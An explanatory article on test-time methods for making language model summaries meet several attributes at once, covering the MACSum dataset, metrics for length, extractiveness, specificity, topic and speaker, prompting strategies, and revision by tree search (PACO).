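# Controlling several attributes of language model output at test time without retraining

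## What does it mean to control several attributes at test time?

Controlled text generation is the task of making a language model produce text with chosen properties, such as a set length, a particular topic or a formal tone. An *attribute* is a property that a person or a program can measure in the finished text. A *constraint* requires an attribute to take a stated value or pass a stated test. For example, a reader sets five constraints at once by asking for a 60-word summary of a meeting that copies most of its wording from the transcript, names many people and places, discusses only the budget, and covers only what the finance director said.

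*Test time* is the stage after training, when people use the model. Control at test time means meeting the constraints without changing this model, called the *base model*. This is useful because retraining a model with billions of parameters is expensive, and different readers want different things from the same document.

### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and this set of probabilities is the *next-token distribution*. A selection rule then picks one token, the program adds it to the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the longer text. The cycle ends when the rule picks a special end token or the text reaches a limit. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of such selection rules and their refinements, write the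 probability of a whole text as a product of these single steps:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T \mid W_0) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}, W_0)$$

Here $W_0$ is the starting text (the prompt), $w_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $T$ is the number of tokens.

Suppose the text so far is "The committee met on" and the model gives "Monday" a probability of 0.5, "Tuesday" 0.3 and "the" 0.2. Greedy search, the simplest rule, always takes the most probable word, "Monday". Sampling draws a word at random using these probabilities, so "Tuesday" comes up in about three runs out of ten. A setting called temperature makes the probabilities more or less even before the draw.

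None of these rules can use the finished text, because it does not exist yet. This is a problem for constraints such as "60 words" or "90% copied", which apply to the text as a whole. *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that left-to-right generation also makes earlier choices hard to revisit. If a model uses the first 55 of its 60 words on background, it has five left for everything else. According to *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), nearly all production models work from left to right. The exceptions are diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked text and fill it in over repeated passes.

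A model's *weights* are the numbers that turn the text so far into a next-token distribution. GPT-2 medium, a 2019 OpenAI model used in several early experiments on control, has 345 million of them. Training changes the weights, but ordinary use does not. With fixed weights, the same preceding text always yields the same distribution, so control has to come from something other than the weights. A user can change the prompt. A programmer can alter the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes from the text to produce the distribution, or alter the distribution itself before the selection rule applies. They can also let the model finish and then pick the best of several outputs or ask for a revision. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) separates methods that score complete responses and keep the best one from methods that adjust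 the probabilities token by token.

Some techniques run at test time but fall outside this definition. Test-time training, which *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes as a rapidly growing area, fine-tunes the model on the user's query as it arrives, so the weights change. Wang and colleagues list ROME among their test-time methods, but it rewrites some of a model's weights to alter a stored fact, so it also falls outside the definition on a strict reading of "fixed weights".

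### Training nothing and training a helper

A method can leave the base model unchanged and still train a separate component to steer it. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) paired an unchanged GPT-2 medium with an attribute model, which scores how well the text fits an attribute. For topics, the attribute model was a list of relevant words with no trained parameters. For sentiment, it was a one-layer classifier with about 1,000 trained parameters per attribute. The method uses the score to adjust the base model's activations at every token. The paper contrasts this with CTRL, a model of 1.6 billion parameters trained with more than 50 control codes that were fixed in advance.

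*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) uses larger trained helpers, which estimate from an unfinished text whether the finished text will have the desired attribute. The method multiplies the base model's probabilities by that estimate, so it needs only the model's output probabilities and no access to its internals. The helpers take little compute to run, but training them takes work. For a task of completing rhymed couplets, Yang and Klein trained three, one each for metre, rhyme and sentence ending, on text drawn from 10 million GPT-2 samples.

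Helper models need not be small, either. *C3TG* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the base model's weights fixed but requires fine-tuning a full language model for each group of attributes. Li and colleagues fine-tuned separate Llama 2 models for emotion, style, tone, topic and toxicity, and they also use Llama 2 for generation. They write that the method "requires no costly model modifications" and describe its auxiliary models as compact. That description fits the classifiers that score drafts, which are built on BERT, a small language model suited to reading text, but not the Llama 2 models.

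"Without retraining" covers two kinds of method. Some train nothing, so a new attribute takes only a sentence in the prompt or a few lines of code that measure it. These methods may still use existing tools, such as a program that finds names in text, but they need no new training for the attribute. Other methods train a helper, so a new attribute requires labelled examples and a training run, and control is only as good as the helper.

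### MACSum, a dataset with five attributes

Summarization is a good test case because the source text gives every attribute something to refer to. *MACSUM* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first summarization dataset in which people wrote summaries to meet requirements on several attributes at once. The MAC-Doc part contains 5,379 summaries of 943 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The MAC-Dial part contains 2,954 summaries of 410 meeting segments, some from committees of the Welsh and Canadian parliaments. The meetings average about 2,750 tokens, compared with 835 for the articles.

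Requests in MACSum combine up to five attributes:

- Length: *short*, *normal* or *long*.
- Extractiveness, the degree to which the summary copies from the source: *normal*, *high* or *full*.
- Specificity, the density of detail: *normal* or *high*.
- Topic: one or more keywords, such as "remote control".
- Speaker: one or more names or roles, such as "Program Manager".

The speaker attribute applies only to MAC-Dial. Under the annotation guidelines, the annotator finds the dialogue turns that the chosen person spoke and summarizes them. A news article may quote people, but it has no dialogue turns.

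Four native English speakers wrote the summaries. They chose the topics and speakers, mostly from lists extracted by software, while a program chose the length, extractiveness and specificity labels at random. Each source text had several combinations of labels, so the dataset contains different summaries of the same text. The annotators had to satisfy all the labels in a combination at once, but in rare cases they could skip one that seemed too difficult.

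Until recently, researchers controlled these attributes through training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BART, an older summarization model, with the attribute labels given either as text before the source or as trained vectors. In *One Arrow, Many Targets*, Roy and Mishra (2024) instead trained adapters, small matrices added to a model's weights, for up to two MACSum attributes at a time.

The labels are imprecise. Zhang and colleagues report that human summaries with different labels differ by a large margin, which is true of length in the MAC-Doc test set but not of specificity. *Short* summaries average 34 tokens, *normal* ones 48 and *long* ones 95, but on their own specificity score, *normal* summaries average 4.67 and *high* ones 4.82. Ryu, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Iterative Controllable Summarization with Large Language Models*, objected that nobody had said how short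 a summary must be to count as short, and they replaced the labels with numbers. For extractiveness they set *normal* at 85%, *high* at 90% and *full* at 100%, close to the averages in the human summaries. An ordinary summary already takes about 85% of its words from the source, which leaves little room between *normal* and *high*.

*Adaptive Planning for Multi-Attribute Controllable Summarization with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Ryu, Do and colleagues, 2025) replaces the labels with numerical targets measured from each human summary. At least one text, the human summary, therefore meets all the numerical targets together, so a failure cannot be blamed on an impossible request.

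### Measuring the five attributes

The measures changed along with the targets.

| Attribute | Measure in Zhang and colleagues | Measure in the 2025 paper by Ryu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of tokens | Number of words |
| Extractiveness | Share of two- and three-word sequences that also occur in the source | Share of summary words that also occur in the source |
| Specificity | Weighted count of verbs, nouns, numerals and all tokens, per sentence | Named entities divided by words |
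| Topic | Share of topic keywords that appear in the summary | Average embedding similarity between summary words and topic words |
| Speaker | Share of summary tokens that the chosen speakers used | Embedding similarity between the summary and the speaker's utterances |

Length is the easiest attribute to explain, but papers measure it differently. Ryu and colleagues' 2024 paper measures it as a percentage of the source's length, and only the later paper uses a plain word count.

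A summary's extractiveness score depends heavily on the measure used. In the MAC-Doc training set, *normal* summaries average about 85% on the word measure and 29% on the sequence measure, while *full* ones average nearly 100% and 63%. The word measure ignores order, and words like "the" and "of" are in almost any source, so a thorough paraphrase can still score high. A summary could rearrange the source's words into a false statement and still count as fully extractive on this measure.

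Specificity now depends on *named entities*, such as the names of people, places and organizations. Ryu and colleagues count them with FLAIR, an off-the-shelf tagging program. The ratio is easy to compute and to state as a target. But it is narrower than what the annotators had in mind, because their guidelines asked for more descriptive content, and a vivid description with no names scores zero.

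Topic and speaker rely on *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of words so that related words lie close together. With $k$ topic words and $n$ summary words, the topic score is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{B}(\text{topic}_j,\text{word}_i)$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the similarity of two embeddings. One MACSum example makes the case for this change. The requested topic was "education", and the human summary described the reopening of the University of Mosul and the schooling of girls under ISIS. It never used the word "education", so a keyword count gives it nothing. The speaker score works on the same principle. It uses BERTScore, a measure that matches the words of two texts by their embeddings, to compare the summary with everything the chosen person said.

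A weakness of both scores is that they vary little. In the 2025 experiments on MAC-Dial, all the systems had topic scores between 0.783 and 0.808, and the human summaries scored 0.796. Several systems scored higher than the human writers, but by margins too small to show that their summaries kept closer to the topic. The narrow range is probably due largely to averaging over every word in the summary, since most words in any sentence have little to do with its topic.

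### Scoring a summary against its targets

Length, extractiveness and specificity are *numerical attributes*. Each has a target number, and overshooting it is as wrong as undershooting it by the same amount. Topic and speaker are *linguistic attributes*, for which higher similarity counts as better and there is no target number. These terms come from the 2024 paper by Ryu and colleagues. The corresponding terms in the 2025 paper are deterministic and non-deterministic.

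The usual score for a numerical attribute is the *mean absolute deviation*, the average distance between the value requested and the value produced. For $N$ summaries with targets $t_i$ and measured values $v_i$, it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lvert v_i - t_i\rvert$$

In a hypothetical example, a user asks for a 30-word summary with 90% extractiveness and 15% specificity. The model's summary has 40 words, 34 of which also occur in the source, and contains 4 named entities. Its extractiveness is 34/40, or 85%, and its specificity is 4/40, or 10%.

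| Attribute | Target | Result | Absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 30 words | 40 words | 10 words |
| Extractiveness | 90% | 85% | 5 percentage points |
| Specificity | 15% | 10% | 5 percentage points |

The deviations in the last column average 6.7, but this figure mixes words with percentage points, so it depends on the unit used for length. If the source has 400 words and length is measured as a percentage of the source, the target becomes 7.5% and the result 10%. The length deviation is then 2.5 points instead of 10 words, and the average drops to 4.2 for the same summary. Ryu and colleagues average deviations in this way in the score that guides PACO, their tree-search method for revising drafts. When length is measured in words, a large miss on length can dominate such a score. Reporting each attribute's deviation separately avoids this problem.

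A 30-word summary also can't hit the example's 15% target exactly, because 15% of 30 words is 4.5 entities. Four entities give 13.3% and five give 16.7%. A yes-or-no test therefore needs some tolerance. In their 2024 experiments, Ryu and colleagues measured extractiveness and length as percentages and accepted values within 5 percentage points of the target. A linguistic attribute needs a threshold instead, and they used the lowest similarity found among the human summaries in the training data. This threshold is lenient, since even the least topical of those summaries meets it.

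Once every constraint has a verdict, there are two ways to count. The *per-constraint pass rate* is the share of single constraints that hold. The *joint pass rate* is the share of outputs in which all of them hold at once. Let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if output $i$ meets constraint $j$ and 0 if it does not. For $m$ outputs with $k$ constraints each, Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, defines them as

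$$\text{per-constraint}=\frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{k}s_{ij}\qquad\qquad\text{joint}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{k}s_{ij}$$

The product equals 1 only if every factor is 1, so a single failure makes the whole output count as a failure. *MDP-GRPO* (2026), which concerns training models to follow several constraints, uses the same two measures under the names soft and hard success rate.

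With a tolerance of 10% of the target for length and 5 points for the two percentages, the invented summary passes on extractiveness and specificity and fails on length. It counts as two passes out of three in the per-constraint rate and as a failure in the joint rate. Over many outputs, the two rates can differ widely. For example, ten summaries with three constraints each might pass 20 of the 30 checks. The joint pass rate is zero if each summary fails one check, but 60% if all ten failures occur in four summaries. In Vasileva's tests of 15 models, the per-constraint rate was about 41% and the joint rate was 5.7% at eight constraints.

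The joint rate is the rate that matters for a user who needs all five properties in one summary. However, it counts a summary one word over the limit as a failure, just like a summary twice as long as the limit, so only the deviations show the difference between them.

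## Why does one prompt listing every attribute often fail?

The simplest way to control five attributes is to ask for all of them at once: "Summarize this meeting in 60 words. Take 90% of the words from the transcript, make 15% of them names, and cover only what the finance director said about the budget." The model writes one summary, and the user accepts it without revision. This method, called *single-pass prompting*, needs only one run and no access to the model's internals.

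### How a prompt steers the text

The instructions are part of the starting text, so every next-token distribution depends on them through *attention*. For each new token, the model gives all earlier tokens weights that add up to one, and tokens with larger weights have more influence on what comes next.

This works well for controlling topic. The word "budget" in the prompt makes words like "spending" and "deficit" more probable at every step, and each of those words makes related words more probable. An off-topic sentence lowers the topic score a little, and the next sentence can return to the subject.

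To end a summary at 60 words, the model must finish a sentence on the 60th word and then make the end token the most probable choice. Otherwise the summary runs over, and a single pass has no later check to catch the error.

Percentages are even harder because the model cannot revise words it has already written. A 60-word summary with 90% extractiveness can contain at most six words that are not in the source. If the first 30 words include eight of these, the summary can reach at most 52/60, or 87%, by 60 words. Copying every later word from the source would bring it to 90% at 80 words, but that exceeds the length target.

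### Keeping count

To stop at 60 words, a model needs to track how many it has written. Xie and Lee (2025) argue in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* that counting is hard because attention has no component that adds one for each word. They gave 11 models sentences of one to ten words and asked how many tokens each contained. Average accuracy was at least 95% for one or two words and below 20% for ten. The wording of the question may explain some of the errors, since it asked for tokens while the correct answer was the number of words.

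Models do represent some quantities internally. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text, its activations represent the number of characters since the last line break. Changing this representation changes where the model breaks the line. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes a similar count in Llama-3.1-8B, and removing it sharply increased line-breaking errors.

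At least one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, can count characters as it writes, but only approximately. Readings of its count were typically off by about five characters on lines of at most 150, and the count restarts at each new line. A 60-word limit requires a count of words over the whole summary. Because the model writes in word pieces (tokens), counting them would not directly give the number of words.

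### Numbers, units and labels

The wording of a length request matters a lot. Retkowski and Waibel (2025), in *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization*, had Llama-3-8B-Instruct summarize 19,299 video transcripts, with no training and no example summaries in the prompt. With no length request, summaries averaged 162 words. The label "short" reduced the average only to 127 words and "brief" to 136, while "moderate" left it at 162 and "long" raised it to 343. Lengths also varied widely around these averages, with a standard deviation of 45 words for "short".

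Numbers worked much better, but only in some units:

| Request | Average result | Summaries that complied |
|---|---|---|
| 3 sentences | 3.01 sentences | 98.6% |
| 8 sentences | 7.88 sentences | 84.6% |
| 50 words | 49.6 words | 79.7% |
| 100 words | 97.9 words | 84.0% |
| 200 words | 169.8 words | 26.8% |
| 50 tokens | 136.4 tokens | 0.8% |
| 150 characters | 269 characters | 7.0% |

Sentence counts had to be exact, while the other units had a tolerance. Sentences are probably easier because there are few of them and punctuation marks the end of each one. But a sentence limit is a poor substitute for a word limit, because the model wrote longer sentences when it had fewer of them. One-sentence summaries averaged 50 words, while the sentences in eight-sentence summaries averaged 22.

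Retkowski and Waibel also tested simple changes to the request. When they began the model's reply with a restatement of the instruction, the standard deviation in length for 50-word summaries fell from 16.6 to 4.9 words. Asking for about 24 words instead of 150 characters raised compliance from 7.0% to 52.1%.

Another correction was to request a different word count from the one wanted, but the adjustment has to suit the model and the target. The formula turns a 200-word target into a request for about 250 words, which raised compliance from 26.8% to 49.5%. It turns a 100-word target into a request for about 113 words, which lowered compliance from 84.0% to 61.7% because the model's output had already been close to 100 words.

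Later work supports using numbers. *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) lists an exact word count, an upper limit and a range among the good strategies for controlling length. For extractiveness and specificity, a number makes the request clear but is less help in meeting it, because the model would have to track two running totals. For extractiveness, it would also have to check each word against the source.

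### Making the count visible

If a model can't keep a reliable count internally, a prompt can have it write the count down. Xie and Lee prompt the model to put a number before each word, counting down to zero, so that it only has to continue a visible sequence. A program removes the numbers afterwards. When they asked GPT-4.1 for texts of specific lengths from 1 to 1,000 words, it produced the exact length in 1.9% of cases with a plain request and in 94.2% with the countdown.

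The gains were smaller on more varied tasks, and quality suffered. On 175 questions with exact word targets, GPT-4.1 hit the target 9.7% of the time with a plain request. For the countdown, Xie and Lee report 74.9% in their results table but above 95% in their abstract. In the same table, a quality score assigned by another model fell from 4.84 to 4.06. When the model wrote a free draft and then rewrote it with the countdown in the same response, the score rose to 5.33 and exact hits fell to 66.9%.

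With Qwen3-8B, a countdown raised exact hits on these questions from 2.3% to 40.6%, but it also increased the average miss from 23 words to 464.

In *Plan-and-Write* (Akinfaderin, Subramanian and Sehwag, 2025), models numbered each word in a draft and then rewrote the same words as a paragraph. Numbered drafts or a related planning prompt controlled length better than plain requests for four of six models. The best result was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose average deviation from the target length fell from about 14% to 8.8%. However, every test used the same document, Amazon's 2023 letter to shareholders.

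Both methods control only length. A prompt could ask for similar running counts of copied words and names, but each count would add more text between the words of the summary, and a countdown already lowered GPT-4.1's quality score.

### The order of the constraints

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) tested in *Order Matters* whether the order in which a prompt lists attributes makes a difference. They combined 200 tasks with ten sets of seven constraints each and put each set in 12 orders, which gave 24,000 prompts for six models. The constraints included length, language, required keywords and the use of commas, and a program checked them all.

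They measured each constraint's difficulty by how often models failed it, and scored an order by comparing it with the order from hardest to easiest. For $n$ constraints the score is

$$\text{CDDI}=\frac{N_{\text{con}}-N_{\text{dis}}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where $N_{\text{con}}$ is the number of pairs in the same order as in the hardest-first list, and $N_{\text{dis}}$ is the number of pairs in the opposite order. The score is 1 when the hardest constraint comes first and −1 when the easiest does.

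Most models did better with the hardest constraints first. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, going from easiest-first to hardest-first raised the per-constraint pass rate from 53.3% to 61.0%. The joint pass rate rose from 1.95% to 3.50%, so at least 96% of outputs still broke some constraint. The gains were also uneven:

| Constraint type | Easiest first | Hardest first |
|---|---|---|
| Response language | 28.2% | 67.1% |
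| No commas | 23.3% | 53.1% |
| Length | 27.5% | 30.0% |
| Required content, such as a postscript | 81.2% | 74.6% |

Length was the hardest type, and its results hardly changed. For a summary, the results suggest putting the numerical attributes before topic and speaker, but Zeng and colleagues did not test extractiveness or specificity, and length would probably improve only slightly.

They also gave the task first and then added the constraints one message at a time. Order mattered more here: the per-constraint compliance rate rose from 44.5% to 70.7% when the hardest constraints came first. But compliance with the length constraint fell from 62.6% to 44.1%, because the model had to rewrite its answer for each later constraint.

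Other orders may work better for other models. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews an experiment in which models were given lists of words to use. GPT-4 more often used words from the start of the list, while Llama-3-8B more often used words from the end. The review also describes tests by Eliav in which the placement and format of a list of rules both mattered, but the best placement differed between models and no format was best for all of them. Repeating the instructions at the end of the prompt looks more promising. In tests by Mittal, this often restored joint compliance to between 90% and 100%.

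### Do instructions fade as the text grows?

Because attention weights add up to one, every new token competes with the instructions for a share. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LaPA²*, studied this for *prefixes*, which are control signals placed before the text. A prefix can be plain words such as "Very positive:" or a set of trained vectors. If all positions attract equal attention on average, the prefix's expected share is

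$$\mathbb{E}[A_P]=\frac{l_{\text{pre}}}{l}$$

where $l_{\text{pre}}$ is the length of the prefix and $l$ the length of everything so far, including the prefix. A 20-token prefix has half the attention after 20 generated tokens and less than 4% after 500. Real attention is not equal, but the measured shares followed a similar curve.

Control also weakened as texts got longer. Yang and colleagues used Air-Decoding, a method that uses prefixes to reweight GPT-2 medium's next-token probabilities, to write 512-token texts with a set sentiment. The first halves matched the sentiment 92.5% of the time and the second halves 74.9%. Control declined much less with the method closest to ordinary prompting, which only puts the prefix first. Its sentiment accuracy fell from 67.5% at 64 tokens to 64.6% at 512, and its topic accuracy stayed around 70%, although its control was weaker to begin with.

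Fading attention to the instructions is unlikely to explain much of the failure in short summaries. If the instructions take 40 tokens, the meeting transcript takes 2,750, and every token gets equal attention, the instructions get 1.43% of the attention before the first word of the summary and 1.39% after 80 tokens. Most of the attention goes to the transcript before writing even begins. Even that may matter little for controlling length, because Retkowski and Waibel found almost no link between transcript length and how far a summary missed its target length.

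Yang and colleagues' remedy adds $\alpha\log(l/l_{\text{pre}})$ to the prefix's raw attention scores before the model turns them into weights. With $\alpha=1/2$, the prefix's share of attention shrinks with the square root of the text's length instead of the length itself. At 512 tokens, this raised Air-Decoding's sentiment accuracy from 89.1% to 94.3%. It also raised perplexity, a measure of how unlikely another language model finds the text, by 55%, from 21.7 to 33.7, though Yang and colleagues call such increases moderate. They controlled only one attribute at a time.

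Other methods strengthen instructions in ordinary prompts. PASTA lowers the attention to everything except the instructions in selected parts of the model, but according to *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026), choosing those parts takes hundreds to thousands of validation examples. SpotLight, the method in *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025), avoids this search and intervenes only when the share of attention on the instructions is too low. It improved instruction following in seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

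*Attend to the Active* (Lv, Qin et al., 2026) deals with prompts whose parts apply at different times, such as "if the review is positive, write a thank-you note; otherwise write an apology". Its method finds the sub-tasks, works out which one is active at each step, and blocks attention to the others. This improved results on several kinds of compound instruction. But the method relies on only one sub-task being active at a time. A summary's length, extractiveness, specificity, topic and speaker all apply to every word, so blocking attention to any of them would hide an instruction the model still needs.

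These methods address instructions that the model neglects, but more attention to "60 words" doesn't give the model a count of the words it has written.

### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning models write working notes before the final answer. In principle, this lets them overcome the limits of a single pass, because a model can draft a summary in its notes, count the words and write a corrected version as the answer.

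Some evidence suggests that reasoning helps models meet length targets. When Xie and Lee used plain prompts to request texts of 1 to 1,000 words, the reasoning model o4-mini produced the exact length 41.6% of the time, compared with 1.9% for GPT-4.1. The two models differ in other ways, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-32B raised its exact matches only from 0.6% to 5.6%, and its average deviation grew from 49% to 68% of the target.

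In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) tested five Qwen3 models on IFEval with reasoning on and off. IFEval has 541 prompts with mixed constraints that a program can check. Reasoning lowered the joint pass rate by only 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, but between 10% and 20% of prompts switched from pass to fail or the reverse.

With reasoning, compliance improved by 5.3 points on average for constraints that involve counting or coordinating the whole answer, such as word counts. It fell by 8.5 points for constraints that depend on exact local form, such as avoiding commas or ending with a set phrase. Part of this drop came from changes in answer length, since it was only about 2 points among answers of similar length with and without reasoning.

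Senthil Kumar formed these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the split in those models partly results from the grouping itself. The four Hunyuan models are the better test because their results weren't used to form the groups. On those models, the first group improved by 11 to 20 points and the second fell by 5 to 10. Still, IFEval's length constraints include loose ones such as "more than 400 words", and neither model family is among the strongest of late 2026.

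The notes often addressed the right constraint, but the answer still failed to meet it. For the counting and coordination group, the correlation between how relevant the notes were to a constraint and whether the answer met it was only about 0.02. Senthil Kumar suggests that models struggle to carry the plan over into the final answer, which they still write one token at a time. Models also don't reliably control the length of the notes. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens of reasoning when the prompt asked for 256, and 735 when it asked for 1,024.

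## Can a model fix a draft one attribute at a time?

A model has trouble keeping count of words, copied words and names while it writes, but a short program can count all three in a finished draft. Revision methods therefore check the draft after the model writes it: a checker compares the summary with the targets, and the model rewrites it. This takes more model runs than a single prompt, and because every rewrite produces a new text, correcting the length can move the extractiveness away from its target.

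### Measuring, explaining and rewriting

Guide-to-explain, the method in the 2024 paper by Ryu and colleagues, works on a single attribute. If the draft summary misses its target by more than 5 percentage points, the next prompt includes the measured value and how to compute it. The model must then explain why its calculation was wrong and revise the summary. The cycle repeats up to 20 times.

Ryu and colleagues compared this with two simpler prompts, one that only repeats the original request and one that gives the measurement without asking for an explanation. In one example, the model had to summarize a 931-word article about Easter in 32.5% of its length, or about 302 words. The first draft had 157 words (16.9%). Repeating the request produced an even shorter summary (9.1%). Giving the measurement raised the length to 23.4%, and the full method raised it to 29.4%, which is close enough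 to the target to pass.

In its explanation, the model calculated that it needed about 302 words. That conversion may be what helps, since models follow word counts better than percentages. The explanation doesn't have to be correct for the revision to improve. In another example, the target was 85% extractiveness and the draft had copied 100% of its words. The model wrongly wrote that the draft had copied 79.4%, but its revision came to 86.8%.

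On news articles, these shares of summaries still missed the target after 20 attempts:

| Model and attribute | Request repeated | Measurement given | Guide-to-explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B, extractiveness | 49.91% | 24.14% | 0.18% |
| Llama3-70B, length | 49.36% | 5.12% | 0.55% |
| GPT-4o, extractiveness | 39.31% | 38.03% | 0.00% |
| GPT-4o, length | 69.84% | 64.90% | 0.00% |

All three prompts had the same number of attempts, so the gain comes from the feedback. When Llama3-70B succeeded with guide-to-explain, it needed an average of 3.2 rewrites for extractiveness and 1.9 for length. The feedback did not seem to lower quality. UniEval, an automatic quality score, was 0.91 for the summaries with controlled extractiveness, compared with 0.79 when the prompt only repeated the request.

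How well the method works depends on the model, however. Llama3-8B failed every time when the prompt repeated the request, but guide-to-explain cut its failure rate to 11.7% for extractiveness and 15.0% for length. Phi-3-medium failed every time on both of these numerical attributes with either prompt. The paper lists Phi-3-medium among the models whose failures fell significantly, but its results show no change for that model on either attribute.

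Meetings were harder to summarize as requested. Llama3-70B's failure rate for extractiveness fell from 29.6% to 0.6%, but for length it fell only from 81.8% to 37.7%. GPT-4o's length failures fell further, from 84.3% to 13.6%. Requests for *long* summaries failed most often, 80% of the time with Llama3-70B and 44% with GPT-4o. Ryu and colleagues set *long* at 32.5% of the source, but human *long* summaries of these meetings average 6%. A third of an average meeting is about 900 tokens, far more than most people would want from a summary.

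The test is lenient for short summaries. The target for a *short* summary is 7.5% of the article's length, or 60 words for an 800-word article. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, anything from 20 to 100 words passes. The near-zero failure rates therefore show that the model can reach roughly the right length, but they are little evidence that it can hit an exact word count.

All these results are for one attribute at a time. When Ryu and colleagues put the measurements and explanations for several attributes into one prompt, no method controlled them all. They then had the model fix the attributes in sequence, with one rewrite for each, starting with the attribute furthest from its target. The results were only modestly better than the first draft and still worse than when controlling a single attribute. They explain that later rewrites undo earlier ones. For example, a summary with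 the right length may change length when the model adjusts its extractiveness. One rewrite per attribute was also few, since a single attribute often needed two or three.

### Searching for an order of revisions

PACO, from the 2025 paper by Ryu and colleagues, allows repeated rewrites and searches for a good order. Five attributes and five rewrites give 3,125 possible sequences, and the best one may differ from summary to summary. PACO explores them with *Monte Carlo tree search*, a technique used in programs that play Go. The search tries out sequences of rewrites and focuses on the rewrites that have led to good results.

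Each node in PACO's tree is a whole summary, and each action is a rewrite aimed at one attribute. Earlier tree searches with language models often used single tokens or sentences as nodes, but for a summary this would make the tree far too large. The search runs as follows:

1. **Start.** The model writes a first summary from a prompt that requests all the attributes. This is the root of the tree.
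2. **Selection.** The program moves down from the root, choosing one action at each summary, until it reaches a node that has no branches yet.
3. **Expansion.** It adds a branch for each attribute. Attributes that the model has already adjusted remain available, because a later rewrite may have disturbed them.
4. **Evaluation.** The model carries out one of these rewrites, and the program measures the new summary and gives it a score.
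5. **Backpropagation.** The program passes the score back up the path and updates the average score of every action that led there.

Steps 2 to 5 make up one simulation. After eight simulations, PACO returns the highest-scoring summary anywhere in the tree, whereas standard versions of the search follow the most visited or highest-valued branch. The root of the tree is the first draft, so the result can never score below that draft.

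Each simulation produces at most one new summary, so PACO compares at most nine. A full tree with five actions and five levels would hold 3,906.

The rewriting prompt is simpler than the one in guide-to-explain. It contains the source text and the earlier summaries, states that the last summary did not follow the instructions, and repeats the target for one attribute. The program doesn't include its measurements in the prompt and uses them only to guide the search and choose the final summary.

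### One selection step

To choose an action, PACO uses a rule called PUCT, short for "predictor upper confidence tree". At summary $s$, it takes the action $a$ with the largest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\,\pi(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average score that has followed from this action, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has chosen it. The sum is the total number of choices made at this summary. The *prior* $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the language model assigns to the action in advance. The factor $c$ sets the weight of exploration. It grows slightly with the number of visits but stays at about 1.25 over eight simulations.

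The first term favours actions that have worked. The second favours actions the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks each time the search picks that action.

Suppose the search has made four choices at some summary, with these invented numbers:

| Rewrite for | Times chosen | Average score | Prior | Exploration term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.333 | 0.633 |
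| Extractiveness | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Specificity | 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.250 | 0.400 |
| Topic | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Speaker | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

For length, the exploration term is 1.25 × 0.40 × √4 / (1 + 2), or 0.333. Length has the highest total, so the search follows that branch again.

Now suppose the summary it finds there scores only 0.12. Backpropagation lowers the average for length to (0.30 + 0.30 + 0.12) / 3, or 0.24. The search has now made five choices, and the totals become 0.520 for length and 0.530 for extractiveness, so it tries extractiveness on its next visit.

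### What the score rewards

The score of a summary combines the two types of attribute:

$$R=\frac{\alpha}{\bar d+\varepsilon}+\frac{\bar s}{\beta}$$

The average deviation of the numerical attributes is $\bar d$, and the average similarity score for topic and speaker is $\bar s$. Ryu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 10. The tiny number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero.

Because the deviation is in the denominator, the same improvement raises the score more when a summary is already close to its targets. Reducing the average deviation from 10 to 5 raises the score by 0.1, from 1/10 to 1/5, while reducing it from 2 to 1 raises the score by 0.5. One near-perfect summary can therefore draw the search toward its branch. Poor summaries have similar scores, since going from 40 to 20 adds only 0.025, so the prior and the exploration term largely decide where the search goes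 among them.

Averaging also lets one attribute make up for another. Imagine two summaries:

| | Extractiveness deviation | Length deviation | Specificity deviation | Average | First term of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 5 points | 5 words | 5 points | 5 | 0.20 |
| Summary B | 1 point | 10 words | 1 point | 4 | 0.25 |

If topic and speaker are equal, PACO returns summary B. But for a user who accepts deviations of up to 5 on each attribute, only summary A meets all the constraints. Ryu and colleagues report average deviations but not how often PACO satisfies every constraint in the same summary.

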